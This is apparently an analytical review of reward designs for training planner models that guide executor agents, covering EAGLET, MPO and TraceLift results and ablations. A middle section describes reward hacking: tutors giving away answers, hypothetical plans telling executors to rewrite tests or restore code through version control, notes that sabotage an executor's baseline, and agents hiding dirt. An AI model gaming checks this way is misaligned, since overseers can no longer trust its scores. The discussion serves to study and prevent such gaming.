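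The format term rarely matters by comparison. If all eight plans have the right tags, it adds 1 to each and cancels out. It determines the update only when no plan in the group earns a gain, in which case the planner learns only formatting from the task.

### A rescue that was partly luck

The figures of 30 and 16 steps come from an ALFWorld task that Si and colleagues describe, in which GPT-4.1, the executor, had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. With no plan, GPT-4.1 picked up a mug, heated it, put it in a cabinet and then repeated "Task complete" until it ran out of steps. MPO's plan sent it to the fridge for a cup, but the fridge held a mug and no cup, and the run ended the same way. With EAGLET's plan, GPT-4.1 finished in 16 steps.

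In the transcript of the run with the plan, GPT-4.1 again heated a mug and put it in a cabinet. It then went to the sink, which it described as a "neutral location", noticed two cups there, and repeated the whole task with one of them. Si and colleagues credit the plan with making the executor choose a cup rather than a mug. The plan may have contributed, since it listed sinks as the second place to search and included an instruction to make sure that the environment had registered success. But GPT-4.1 didn't go to the sink to look for a cup. If one of the training executors had produced these two runs, the plan would have earned 12.8, even though the success owed a good deal to chance.

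### Two plans that the rewards rank differently

Adding up thresholded gains from two executors can favor a plan that harms one of them. For example, on the same task as before, the novice succeeds 25% of the time alone and the expert 88%. Plan A helps both, while Plan B helps the novice more but slightly lowers the expert's success rate.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Novice's success rate with the plan | 0.40 | 0.50 |
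| Expert's success rate with the plan | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Summed completion rate | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Summed signed gain | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Summed thresholded gain, without the step factor | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The last row uses the expected value of the thresholded gain, q(1 − q₀), for each executor:

plan A: 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.12 = 0.300 + 0.118 = 0.418

plan B: 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.375 + 0.102 = 0.477

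Completion and signed gain both favor plan A by 0.03, and the margin is the same because the baselines cancel when the two plans are compared. Thresholded gain favors plan B. It weights the novice's successes by 0.75 and the expert's by 0.12, so one extra point of success for the novice offsets a six-point loss for the expert.

The filter from EAGLET's first stage would rank these plans the other way round. With one pair of runs per executor, plan A would pass 84% of the time and plan B 76%, because a plan must pass with both executors, whereas in the reward the novice's gain can offset the expert's loss.

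The step factor could put plan A back in first place, because experts tend to finish sooner, so a plan would earn more for rescuing the expert. If unguided failures last 30 steps and each executor's successful runs have a fixed length, plan B still wins unless the expert's successful runs are at least nine steps shorter than the novice's.

A developer who mainly wants to help weak executors might accept this weighting, but it fits less well with Si and colleagues' aim of writing plans that support executors at different skill levels. Summing the signed gains would remove the extra weight. A developer could also use the lower of the two signed gains as the reward, which is 0.10 for plan A and −0.03 for plan B. A plan that harmed either executor could then not earn a positive reward.

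### Results with weak and strong executors

Si and colleagues tested the finished planner on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. The scores below are averages over five test sets, since ALFWorld and ScienceWorld each have one set of familiar and one of unfamiliar situations:

| Executor | No plan | MPO's plans | EAGLET's plans | EAGLET's gain over no plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (novice) | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 19.9 |
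| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with GiGPO (expert) | 82.8 | 84.2 | 87.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 3.6 |

The plans helped every executor on every test set, but the gains shrank as the executors' scores approached the maximum. GPT-5 improved most on ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms, where its score rose from 83.6 to 90.7, a gain of nine or ten tasks out of 134. It gained between 1.9 and 4.8 points on the other four sets.

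The plans also helped models that had no part in the scoring. On ALFWorld, they raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 73.4 to 83.9 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 76.3 to 88.1. They eliminated about 39% of Qwen's failures, the same share as for the novice, and about half of the larger Llama's. If the planner had mostly learned tricks that suit the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Qwen should have benefited less. MPO's plans, which Xiong and colleagues scored with the novice alone, brought the same two models to about 82 and 86, so much of the transfer doesn't require a second executor.

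EAGLET's lead over MPO is similar for all four executors in the table, at 2.8 to 3.9 points. Si and colleagues attribute the better results with skilled executors to their reinforcement-learning stage. They may be right, but the comparison can't show how much the reward contributed, because the two systems differ in almost every other respect as well. EAGLET's planner imitates a newer and stronger model, reasons before it writes a plan, and learns through GRPO instead of DPO.

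Executors also needed fewer steps with EAGLET's plans. Averaged over ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the figures were:

| Executor | No plan | MPO's plans | EAGLET's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 9.4 |

These averages almost certainly leave out failed runs. Without a plan, GPT-4.1 failed 28% of the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, and Si and colleagues report an average of 9.9 steps. If that average included failures and each lasted 30 steps, they would account for 8.3 of the 9.9. The successful runs would then have averaged about two steps, too few to fetch an object and put it somewhere. The executors finished more tasks with EAGLET's plans, and the additional tasks were probably among the harder ones, so the plans may have shortened comparable runs by more than the averages suggest.

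This improvement is somewhat surprising, because the planner gets no reward for speeding up an ALFWorld task that the executor already solves. A planner that learns to write direct plans for tasks the novice fails may well write direct plans for the rest. The same features, such as a sensible order in which to search a room, could both help the novice complete a task it would otherwise fail and save time on one it already solves.

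### Testing the parts of EAGLET

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Si and colleagues trained several variants and tested them on ALFWorld with GPT-4.1 as the executor. GPT-4.1 had no part in the scoring, so these tests measure how well the plans transfer. The score is the average of the results in familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The task counts follow from the percentages for the 140 familiar and 134 unfamiliar tasks:

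| Planner | Score | Tasks completed out of 274 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 207 |
| Imitation only | 79.6 | 218 |
| Imitation, then completion reward from the novice | 81.5 | 223 |
| Imitation, then gain reward from the novice | 82.7 | 227 |
| Imitation, then gain reward from the expert | 80.0 | 219 |
| Imitation, then gain reward from two unrelated models | 82.5 | 226 |
| Imitation, then gain reward from three homologous models | 83.4 | 228 |
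| Full method, gain reward from novice and expert | 84.0 | 230 |

Each point corresponds to about three tasks. Si and colleagues reduced the noise by having the planner write two sets of plans and running the executor twice with each. If those four runs per task were independent, the difference between two scores near 82 would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. This estimate doesn't include variation between training runs: two planners trained the same way from different random seeds would not score exactly the same, and the table doesn't show how much they would differ.

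By this standard, there is good evidence that planning helps. GPT-4.1 completes 23 more tasks with the full method than it does alone. About half of that gain comes from imitation. After that stage, the small planner's plans help GPT-4.1 as much as the plans GPT-4.1 writes for itself, which score 79.5. Reinforcement learning with the full reward adds 12 more tasks, or 4.4 points, which is more than chance in the test runs would easily produce.

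The case for the new reward is weaker. Replacing the novice's completion rate with the full reward adds 2.5 points, or about seven tasks. Scores improved in both halves of the test set, by 2.0 points in familiar rooms and 3.0 in unfamiliar ones, which counts in its favor. But the full reward adds a threshold, a preference for short runs and an expert, and the 2.5 points can't be divided among these three changes with any confidence.

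The variant that uses only the novice's gain reward comes closest to isolating the effect of comparing with an unguided run. It scores 1.2 points more than the variant that uses the novice's completion reward, a difference of between three and four tasks. If the difference is real, it would have to come from the threshold or the preference for short runs, because subtracting the novice's unguided score has no effect in GRPO, where a shared baseline cancels.

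The most direct test of whether a second executor helps is to add the expert to the novice's gain reward. This yields a further 1.3 points, or about three tasks, which is less than the standard error.

### What the expert's low score shows

The gain reward computed from the expert alone gave the worst result of any reward in the table. The planner scored 80.0, completing about one more task than it had after imitation and 11 fewer than with the full method. The 11-task gap is hard to explain by luck in the test runs alone.

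Si and colleagues give two reasons: the expert's reward is sparse, and a capable executor can complete the task through its own planning, "thereby providing a high reward for a low-quality plan". The first reason fits the gain reward they used, but the second describes the completion reward. Under the gain reward, a plan scores 0 if the expert solves the task both with and without it, regardless of the plan's quality.

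Suppose the expert consistently solves 88% of tasks alone. Every plan for those tasks then has a gain of 0, so the planner can learn only from the remaining 12%. The expert will fail some of these with any plan, which makes the signal even sparser.

If the expert's results vary from run to run, a useless plan can earn credit when the unguided run fails and the guided run succeeds. On a task with an 88% success rate, a useless plan earns credit 10.6% of the time, compared with 12% for a perfect plan. A version of the second explanation therefore works, but the problem comes mainly from the threshold and the separate runs, and only slightly from the expert's ability to rescue a bad plan.

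The argument about false patterns was about the completion reward of a capable executor. Si and colleagues trained no planner with that reward, as becomes clear when the results are set out by executor:

| Executor used for scoring | Completion reward | Gain reward |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| Expert | not tested | 80.0 |
| Both | not tested | 84.0 |

A completion reward from the expert alone wasn't tested, and the result for the expert's gain reward doesn't show how it would have done. Unlike the gain reward, it would penalize plans that make the expert fail. Groups would also have mixed results more often. With eight plans and a success rate of 88%, 64% of groups would contain both successes and failures, although many of those differences would again be due to chance. The expert's completion reward might therefore have done better than 80.0. The sum of both executors' completion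 rewards was also untested. Testing it would have shown whether EAGLET still needs a comparison with unguided runs once it has two executors.

### Unrelated models and a third executor

The evidence for using executors from the same model family is also thin. Si and colleagues kept the novice but replaced the expert with a GiGPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the score fell from 84.0 to 82.5, a loss of about four tasks. They take this as support for using related models, but the replacement changed the expert's abilities as well as its family. Even before GiGPO training, Qwen2.5-7B completes far more ALFWorld tasks than Llama-3.1-8B, and an expert from any family contributes little to a thresholded reward if it rarely fails.

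Si and colleagues also tried a third homologous executor of intermediate skill, a Llama model trained with ETO, a method for learning from failed attempts. Adding it to the other two in the reward lowered the score to 83.4, while adding it to the filter instead raised the score to 84.4. They suggest that the third model may have added redundant or conflicting signals to the reward, and they kept two models in the filter to save time and cost. The differences amount to between one and two tasks, so they may be due to chance.

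The other tests of the filter follow the same pattern as those of the reward:

| Executors used in the filter | Score |
|---|---|
| No filter | 81.7 |
| Expert only | 82.5 |
| Two unrelated models | 82.8 |
| Novice only | 83.1 |
| Novice and expert (full method) | 84.0 |
| Three homologous models | 84.4 |

Filtering seems to help, since all five filtered versions beat the unfiltered one. Every version still had the full reward in its second stage. The order of the filters is uncertain, but the novice-only filter again did slightly better than the expert-only one. The novice fails most tasks alone, so a filter based on it has few chances to detect a plan that makes it do worse. The expert should be better at detecting harm, so its lower result suggests either that harmful plans were uncommon in DeepSeek's output or that the difference is noise.

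### Newer executors

The GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 versions used as executors in these experiments date from April and August 2025, and agents have since come close to solving ALFWorld without a trained planner. In *MemPlan*, GPT-5.1 completed 98.5% of 134 tasks by reasoning and acting one step at a time, while GPT-5 with EAGLET's plans completed 90.7% of the unfamiliar set. GPT-5.1 was allowed 150 steps per task instead of 30, but it rarely needed the extra steps. Its runs averaged 10.9 steps, and if its two failures used the full 150, the successful runs averaged about 9. A plan could turn failure into success on only those two tasks, so GPT-5.1 would contribute almost nothing to EAGLET's reward as the expert executor.

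Later tests of planners have mostly used MPO. *As Expected?* gave MPO's published plans to three newer models on the 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 actions:

| Executor | Tasks completed without plans | Tasks completed with MPO's plans | Change in token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 118 | −9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 123 | 121 | +15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 127 | 127 | −37% |

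The token cost is the amount of text that the executor reads and writes, weighted by price. The smallest model still benefits from the plans, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. DeepSeek-V3.2 completes no more tasks with the plans than without them, but its token cost falls by about a third. EAGLET's reward would miss most of this benefit because it gives no credit for a faster run on a task that the executor already solves. As executors get close to solving every task, these savings become the main benefit a planner can offer, and a developer who wants them would have to reward short runs on solved tasks too. The results for Qwen3.5-9B show that plans can also make a capable executor slower.

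Other work from 2026 returned to scoring with one executor or with completion rates. *Correct Is Not Enough* measures the gain of a single frozen executor. Its tests use an executor from the planner's own model family, so they don't show whether the reasoning traces would help other models. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains a planner to adapt how detailed its plans are, and it builds preference pairs by running an executor repeatedly, as MPO does. It tests the plans with five small executors, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, against MPO's plans, an untrained planner's plans and no plans. None of these papers tests the two-executor reward, so the evidence for it still comes from the comparisons that Si and colleagues made with GPT-4.1.

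## Why a plan that helps can still be a bad plan

Marginal gain measures how much a plan changes the executor's result, whatever the reason for the change. A plan can produce a gain by giving away the answer, or by getting the executor to break a rule that the score doesn't cover. A plan that contains a mistake can also produce a gain if the executor gets past the mistake. In some systems, a planner could raise its gain by making the executor worse at working alone. More runs don't solve these problems, because the measured gain may already be accurate.

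### Handing over the answer

The best-documented case comes from tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to help a frozen student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with mathematics problems. The student corresponds to the executor, and the tutor's messages correspond to the plan. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again with the whole conversation in its prompt, and its success rate was the tutor's reward. Because the tutor was trained with GRPO, subtracting the student's earlier success rate from this reward would not have affected training.

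Trained on this reward alone, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 points, compared with 11.3 before training. It also gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3%. Sometimes it appeared to teach but asked questions that contained pieces of the answer, such as "2+3=?".

The reward assumes that the executor still does the work the score is meant to measure. That assumption fails if the planner puts the answer in the plan. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants solved problems and the planner works out the answers itself, since the planner has become the solver. It does harm when the executor is supposed to learn something, or when the planner can see answers in training that it won't have in use. A planner that could read the answers to 1,000 training problems would get the highest possible gain by copying them into its plans, and would learn nothing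 about planning.

That example is hypothetical for planners, but some training environments do reveal answers to the model. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 60 environments that returned the reference answer in some form, usually through feedback, error messages or extra data in a tool's output. One of them, a set of software tasks called SWE-rebench V2, listed the hidden tests by name after every failed attempt and showed which had passed.

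Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' safeguard was to have a judge model check each conversation for leaks and unhelpful teaching, and to subtract a penalty if it objected:

| Penalty | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

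The smallest penalty removed most of the leaks with a drop of only about 5 points, so much of the tutor's benefit did not depend on giving away solutions. The values in the later rows go up and down, which suggests that chance in training affects them.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the tutor's incentive to state the answer by changing the test. Their student has to solve a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story, and it sees only its own side of the conversation, so stating the answer no longer helps directly. The tutor also gets a fixed penalty, however much the student improved, if a judge model finds that the tutor gave away the solution or said something false.

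Both measures mattered. A tutor with 4 billion parameters gave away the solution in 61% of conversations without the gates, and still did so in 31% with them. The student's gain was almost the same, at 23% and 25% of the possible improvement. The new test stopped rewarding leaks but didn't penalize them, and as Macina and colleagues put it, "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". They trained each variant only once.

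Hiding the answer from the planner is a simpler protection. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) measured how often several teacher models leaked information when giving feedback to one student model. A judge found leaks in at most 5% of responses, and the rate was lowest when the teacher had seen neither the answer nor the solution.

Xia and colleagues have to show their hint writer the reference solution, so they lower a hint's reward the more the reasoner relies on it. If ρ is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the hint makes the reasoner's correct solutions, then

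success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint × e^(−ρ)

Suppose the reasoner succeeds 80% of the time with a hint. If ρ is 0.5, it must succeed at least 49% of the time without the hint. If ρ is 4, as it might be for a hint that states the answer, the formula guarantees a success rate of only 1.5% without it. This check suits hints that a model should eventually do without, but it would be a poor test of a household plan, which should contain something the executor relies on.

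### Mistakes that the executor survives

A plan can contain a mistake and still have a positive gain, because the gain is the combined effect of everything in the plan. Suppose an executor solves a programming task 50% of the time alone. A plan with four good steps and one wrong one raises this to 70%, a gain of 0.20, because the executor usually notices the error. With the error corrected, the plan would raise it to 75%.

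GRPO can learn to avoid the mistake only from the 5-point difference between the two plans. That difference would be twice its standard error after about 640 runs with each plan. If the executor always noticed the mistake, there would be no difference to learn from, and the planner might keep making a mistake that would cause a less careful executor to fail.

Macina and colleagues' experiment contains a likely example. A separate model rated the tutors' factual accuracy from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.19 with the gates to 3.43 without them, although the student's gain hardly changed. The researchers removed both gates together, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from removing the accuracy check. An accuracy check is the obvious safeguard, but it catches only the mistakes the judge recognizes.

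### Breaking a rule that the score ignores

The reward also relies on the score covering everything the developer cares about. Suppose an executor must repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and succeeds 40% of the time without a plan. One plan explains the fault and raises success to 70%. Another tells the executor to rewrite the tests so that they always pass, which raises it to 100%. The gains are 0.3 and 0.6, so the second plan gets the higher reward. A penalty of 1 for altering the tests would reduce that reward to −0.4.

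Subtracting the baseline can make this problem worse. If the executor already rewrites the tests when it works alone, it passes them every time. A plan that gets it to repair the program instead, and passes 70% of the time, then has a gain of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3.

Agents acting on their own have learned to break such rules. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a small reinforcement-learning agent earned a reward of 23 but a true cleaning score of 0, because it had learned to cover dirt. Adding a penalty to the reward stopped this. The new agent's true score was 2 out of a possible 4, but it earned the same 23 on the original reward, so that reward could not be used to tell which agent had cleaned.

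Text that urges an agent to maximize its reward can also do harm. *GRACE-DS* (2026) tested prompts that told data-science agents to do this. The prompts raised the reward only slightly, if at all, and lowered the quality of the agents' work on hidden tests.

A planner that learns to recommend violations to an executor is still hypothetical, but some training environments would reward one. *Avalon-M1* describes a set of software tasks, SWE-smith, in which a standard version-control command restored the original, correct code. A plan consisting of that command could turn certain failure into success and earn a gain of 1. In other environments, the agent could plant the file from which the test program read its reward. The safeguards are to close such loopholes and check separately for violations. Scoring plans with more executors wouldn't help, because the command would work for all of them.

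### Lowering the baseline

The gain also rises if the executor scores lower without the plan. Difference rewards assume that an agent can't influence the score subtracted from its own. A frozen executor that starts every run afresh meets this condition.

Rewarding a planner for how much its plan raises the executor's success rate could fail if the two share memory. Suppose an executor succeeds 60% of the time alone and 80% with a plan, and the planner can also save notes that the executor reads in every run. If the notes are misleading and only the plan corrects them, the executor might succeed 30% of the time without the plan and still 80% with it. The measured gain would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the executor did no better with the plan than before. GRPO compares each plan's reward with the group average, so the change would cancel out if all plans in a group shared one baseline.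 If each plan came with its own notes and its own baseline run, the planner would learn to write the notes that most harmed the executor when it worked without the plan.

This case is also hypothetical, but *Memory Intelligence Agent* describes a system with some of the necessary parts. Its planner and executor together produce memories that later go into the planner's training data. A developer who added a gain reward to such a system would have to keep the planner's memories out of the baseline run, or measure the baseline before the planner wrote anything. Macina and colleagues measure the baseline first. Their student attempts each test problem 16 times before any tutoring, and they store the result.

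An executor that trains with plans can also get worse at working without them, which inflates the reported gain from plans. If the planner trains alongside the executor, GRPO does not reward the planner for causing this decline, because it compares all plans in a group using the same version of the executor.

The solo answers in the Solver's reward are Li and colleagues' safeguard against such dependence, but their weight changes during training. The weight on the joint answer is

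g = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ/σ))

where μ is the Thinker's average contribution and σ is its standard deviation. The solo answer gets the remaining weight, 1 − g. If the Thinker rescues 30% of answers and spoils 10%, μ is 0.2, σ is 0.6 and the solo answer gets a weight of 0.42. But suppose the Solver becomes so dependent that the Thinker rescues 80% of answers and spoils none. Then μ is 0.8, σ is 0.4 and the weight on the solo answer falls to 0.12, so the protection is weakest when the Solver most needs it.

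This doesn't seem to have happened in their experiments. On MATH500, the three trained Solvers they tested without the Thinker scored 1.6 to 5.8 points higher than the untrained pairs working together.

Joint training can also raise the baseline against which a plan's gain is measured. Labiosa and Hanna trained their reactive policy to imitate the planner's actions, so every call to the planner produced examples that made the next call less necessary. If that planner were rewarded for gain, its reward would shrink as the reactive policy learned from it.

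Freezing the executor prevents all these changes, but the evidence is mixed on whether it lowers performance. *Planner Matters!* (2026) compared training only the planner with training one set of weights to both plan and execute. The planner-only version did better on two sets of tasks (68.3% to 48.8% and 28.9% to 13.3%), tied on a third, and did worse on a fourth (38.1% to 42.9%). Lu and colleagues found an advantage for a single model doing both jobs.

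### TraceLift's quality score

The reward in *Correct Is Not Enough* is a reply mainly to the problem of surviving mistakes. For each reasoning trace, the TraceLift reward is

R = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × m × u

V is 1 if the executor's output passes the tests or matches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The quality score m ranges from 0 to 1, and u is the gain measured by comparing three executor runs with the trace to three without it.

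The quality score comes from a separate model, trained beforehand on 6,000 groups of traces, half for programming problems and half for school mathematics problems. Each group had one sound trace and at least four flawed versions of it. A language model made each flawed version by inserting a small error of a chosen type, such as an arithmetic slip, a missing case or an unsuitable algorithm. Another language model graded every trace on five qualities. The quality model learned to predict these grades and to rank the sound trace above flawed ones for the same problem.

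The quality model scored the sound trace higher in 99% of pairs from 299 groups of mathematics traces held back from training. It gave sound traces an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.27. The flaws were of the same seven types as those in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model detects mistakes a planner makes on its own.

The training data also had to discourage traces that give away the answer. For programming, a filter cut off each trace before any finished code, and one of the five grades was for not revealing the implementation. The protection was weaker for mathematics. The filter removed the line marking the final answer, but none of the five grades was for withholding the answer, and one was for correct calculation.

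The trained planners' mathematics traces include answers. In one example, the planner calculates 99² + 99 + 1 by rewriting 99² as (100 − 1)² = 9801, then gives the total, 9901, so the executor only has to copy it. The planner based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.2% on the mathematics problems when it answered them itself and 69.2% when it passed its reasoning to the executor. Its improvement in mathematics therefore seems to come from solving problems better, and is little evidence that it has learned to guide another model.

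### How quality and gain combine

The expected value of V is the executor's success rate with the trace, which equals its baseline q₀ plus the gain u. The expected reward is therefore

0.5 × q₀ + 0.5 × (1 + m) × u

For an executor that succeeds 60% of the time alone, this gives:

| Gain | Reward with quality 0.2 | Reward with quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

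If the gain is zero, the quality score adds nothing, so a trace can't earn extra reward just for being well written. If the gain is negative, a higher quality score lowers the reward, whereas EAGLET's reward gives harmful plans 0.

The top row shows how the reward can discourage a mistake even when the executor solves the task despite it. If two traces help equally, the sounder one gets a higher reward. But the middle row applies to every task that the executor always solves, with or without the trace, and on those tasks a flawed trace gets the same reward as a sound one.

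A high quality score can also outweigh only a limited difference in gain. The factor 1 + m lies between 1 and 2, so a trace with more than twice the gain of another always has the higher expected reward. Suppose a leaky trace has a gain of 0.362 and an honest one has a gain of 0.212, the gains of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutors trained with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.5. Even if the honest trace had a perfect quality score, the leaky one would have the higher expected reward unless its own quality score was below about 0.17. Macina and colleagues' gates are stricter, because no gain can make up for failing them.

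The quality score probably had a small effect on each comparison. Late in training, the average measured gain was about 0.08, so the typical quality difference between a sound and a flawed trace, 0.66, changes the reward by 0.5 × 0.66 × 0.08 = 0.026. A single run determines V, and chance variation in that run can contribute a standard deviation of 0.25.

### Results for three model families

*Correct Is Not Enough* compares TraceLift with a planner trained on V alone, which is the completion reward. The scores are the percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks in each subject, with an executor from the planner's own model family:

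| Model | Subject | Untrained planner | Completion reward | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming | 50.49 | 52.28 | 54.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 46.51 | 64.72 | 69.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 25.81 | 32.49 | 34.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 12.74 | 22.13 | 23.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 64.74 | 65.88 | 68.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 71.20 | 71.50 | 72.34 |

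TraceLift did better on all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the differences are small, so this consistency is the best evidence for TraceLift.

The largest improvement, in mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, was 155 more problems solved. Of these, 63 came from SVAMP, a set of 300 simple word problems on which the completion-trained planner scored only 68.67%. These planners were trained with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. When the experimenters trained all the weights, the completion-trained planner scored 83.67% on SVAMP, and TraceLift's overall lead in mathematics fell from 4.5 points to 1.8. Part of the larger lead may therefore reflect one poor training run with the completion reward. In programming, TraceLift's lead was similar with either method, at 2.6 and 2.4 points.

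The paper describes its scores as averages over three runs with different random seeds. But all 36 individual programming scores for the three families correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, which would almost never happen if they were averages over three separately trained planners. The three runs were more likely repeated tests of one trained planner. The tests used deterministic decoding, so repeating them would not show how much results vary between training runs.

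### Taking the reward apart

Further experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on programming removed parts of the reward. The last column follows from the percentages and the sizes of the benchmarks, which have 1,228 items in total:

| Reward | Formula | Score | Items solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | V | 52.28 | 642 |
| Quality without gain | 0.5V + 0.5m | 51.55 | 633 |
| Quality times gain, without V | m × u | 52.69 | 647 |
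| Full TraceLift reward | 0.5V + 0.5mu | 54.89 | 674 |

Adding the quality score without the gain did not help. This fits the argument that well-written traces aren't necessarily useful, because a trace can earn the quality bonus even if it makes the executor fail. The full reward led to 32 more solved items than completion alone, and 27 more than quality times gain.

Varying the number of runs used to estimate the gain gives an idea of how far to trust these differences:

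| Runs with and without the trace | Largest standard deviation of the measured gain | Score | Items solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 53.75 | 660 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 54.89 | 674 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 53.18 | 653 |

If noise in the measured gain were the main obstacle, averaging over five runs should have worked at least as well as averaging over three. The extra averaging leaves the expected difference between two traces unchanged, and GRPO rescales the rewards anyway, so it shouldn't have hidden useful differences, as the paper suggests it did.

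Ordinary variation between training runs, which is about 20 items, is a more likely reason. The drop from three runs to five also comes from few distinct problems, since 15 of the 21 lost items are from HumanEval and HumanEval+, which contain the same 164 problems with different tests.

The differences of 9 and 5 items between completion alone and the two partial rewards therefore mean little. Even the full reward's lead is uncertain, because it shrinks from 32 items with three runs to 11 with five, which measure the gain more accurately.

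### Whether gain alone rewards wrong answers

*Correct Is Not Enough* says that without V, the reward can favor traces that improve on the baseline while the executor still produces wrong output. Using gain can't cause this problem among traces written for the same task. They all have the same baseline, so ranking them by gain is the same as ranking them by success rate. Suppose an executor succeeds 10% of the time alone and 30% with a trace. That trace has a gain of 0.2 even though most of its runs fail, but a trace that led to success 60% of the time would have a gain of 0.5 and rank higher. If the executor always fails with a trace, that trace can't have a positive gain.

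The experiment also didn't test gain alone, because it multiplied the gain by quality. That product can rank traces wrongly:

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Quality score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Quality × gain | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| (1 + quality) × gain | 0.44 | 0.095 |

Trace B wins under the product, although trace A helps eight times as much. Adding V changes the factor from m to 1 + m, apart from a constant, so trace A wins easily. According to the paper's mathematical appendix, when the quality score is near zero, the product discards the information about whether the trace helped, whereas the full reward keeps at least half of it. V is therefore useful as protection against errors in the quality score, though a reward based on gain alone wouldn't need that protection.

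### A judge that gave nearly everything full marks

The quality term is useful only if its scores differ between traces. In another variant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the trained quality model and graded each trace using the same written criteria. It gave 573 of 600 traces (95.5%) a perfect score, and the average score was 0.99.

If every trace gets a score of 1, the expected reward becomes q − 0.5q₀. Within a task, this reward ranks traces by success rate alone, so the judge adds computation but no information about quality. The planner trained this way solved 633 items, 9 fewer than the planner trained with the completion reward.

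TraceLift's lead could have come from extra executor runs, since its reward uses up to seven per trace and the completion reward uses one. But the failed variant with the lenient judge had those extra runs too, and they didn't help. Replacing the judge with the trained quality model in the same formula led to 41 more solved items, about twice the spread between the results for one, three and five runs. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the quality score itself contributed, though it rests on one planner of each kind. Developers who use a judge for this kind of reward should check during training how much its scores vary between traces for the same task.
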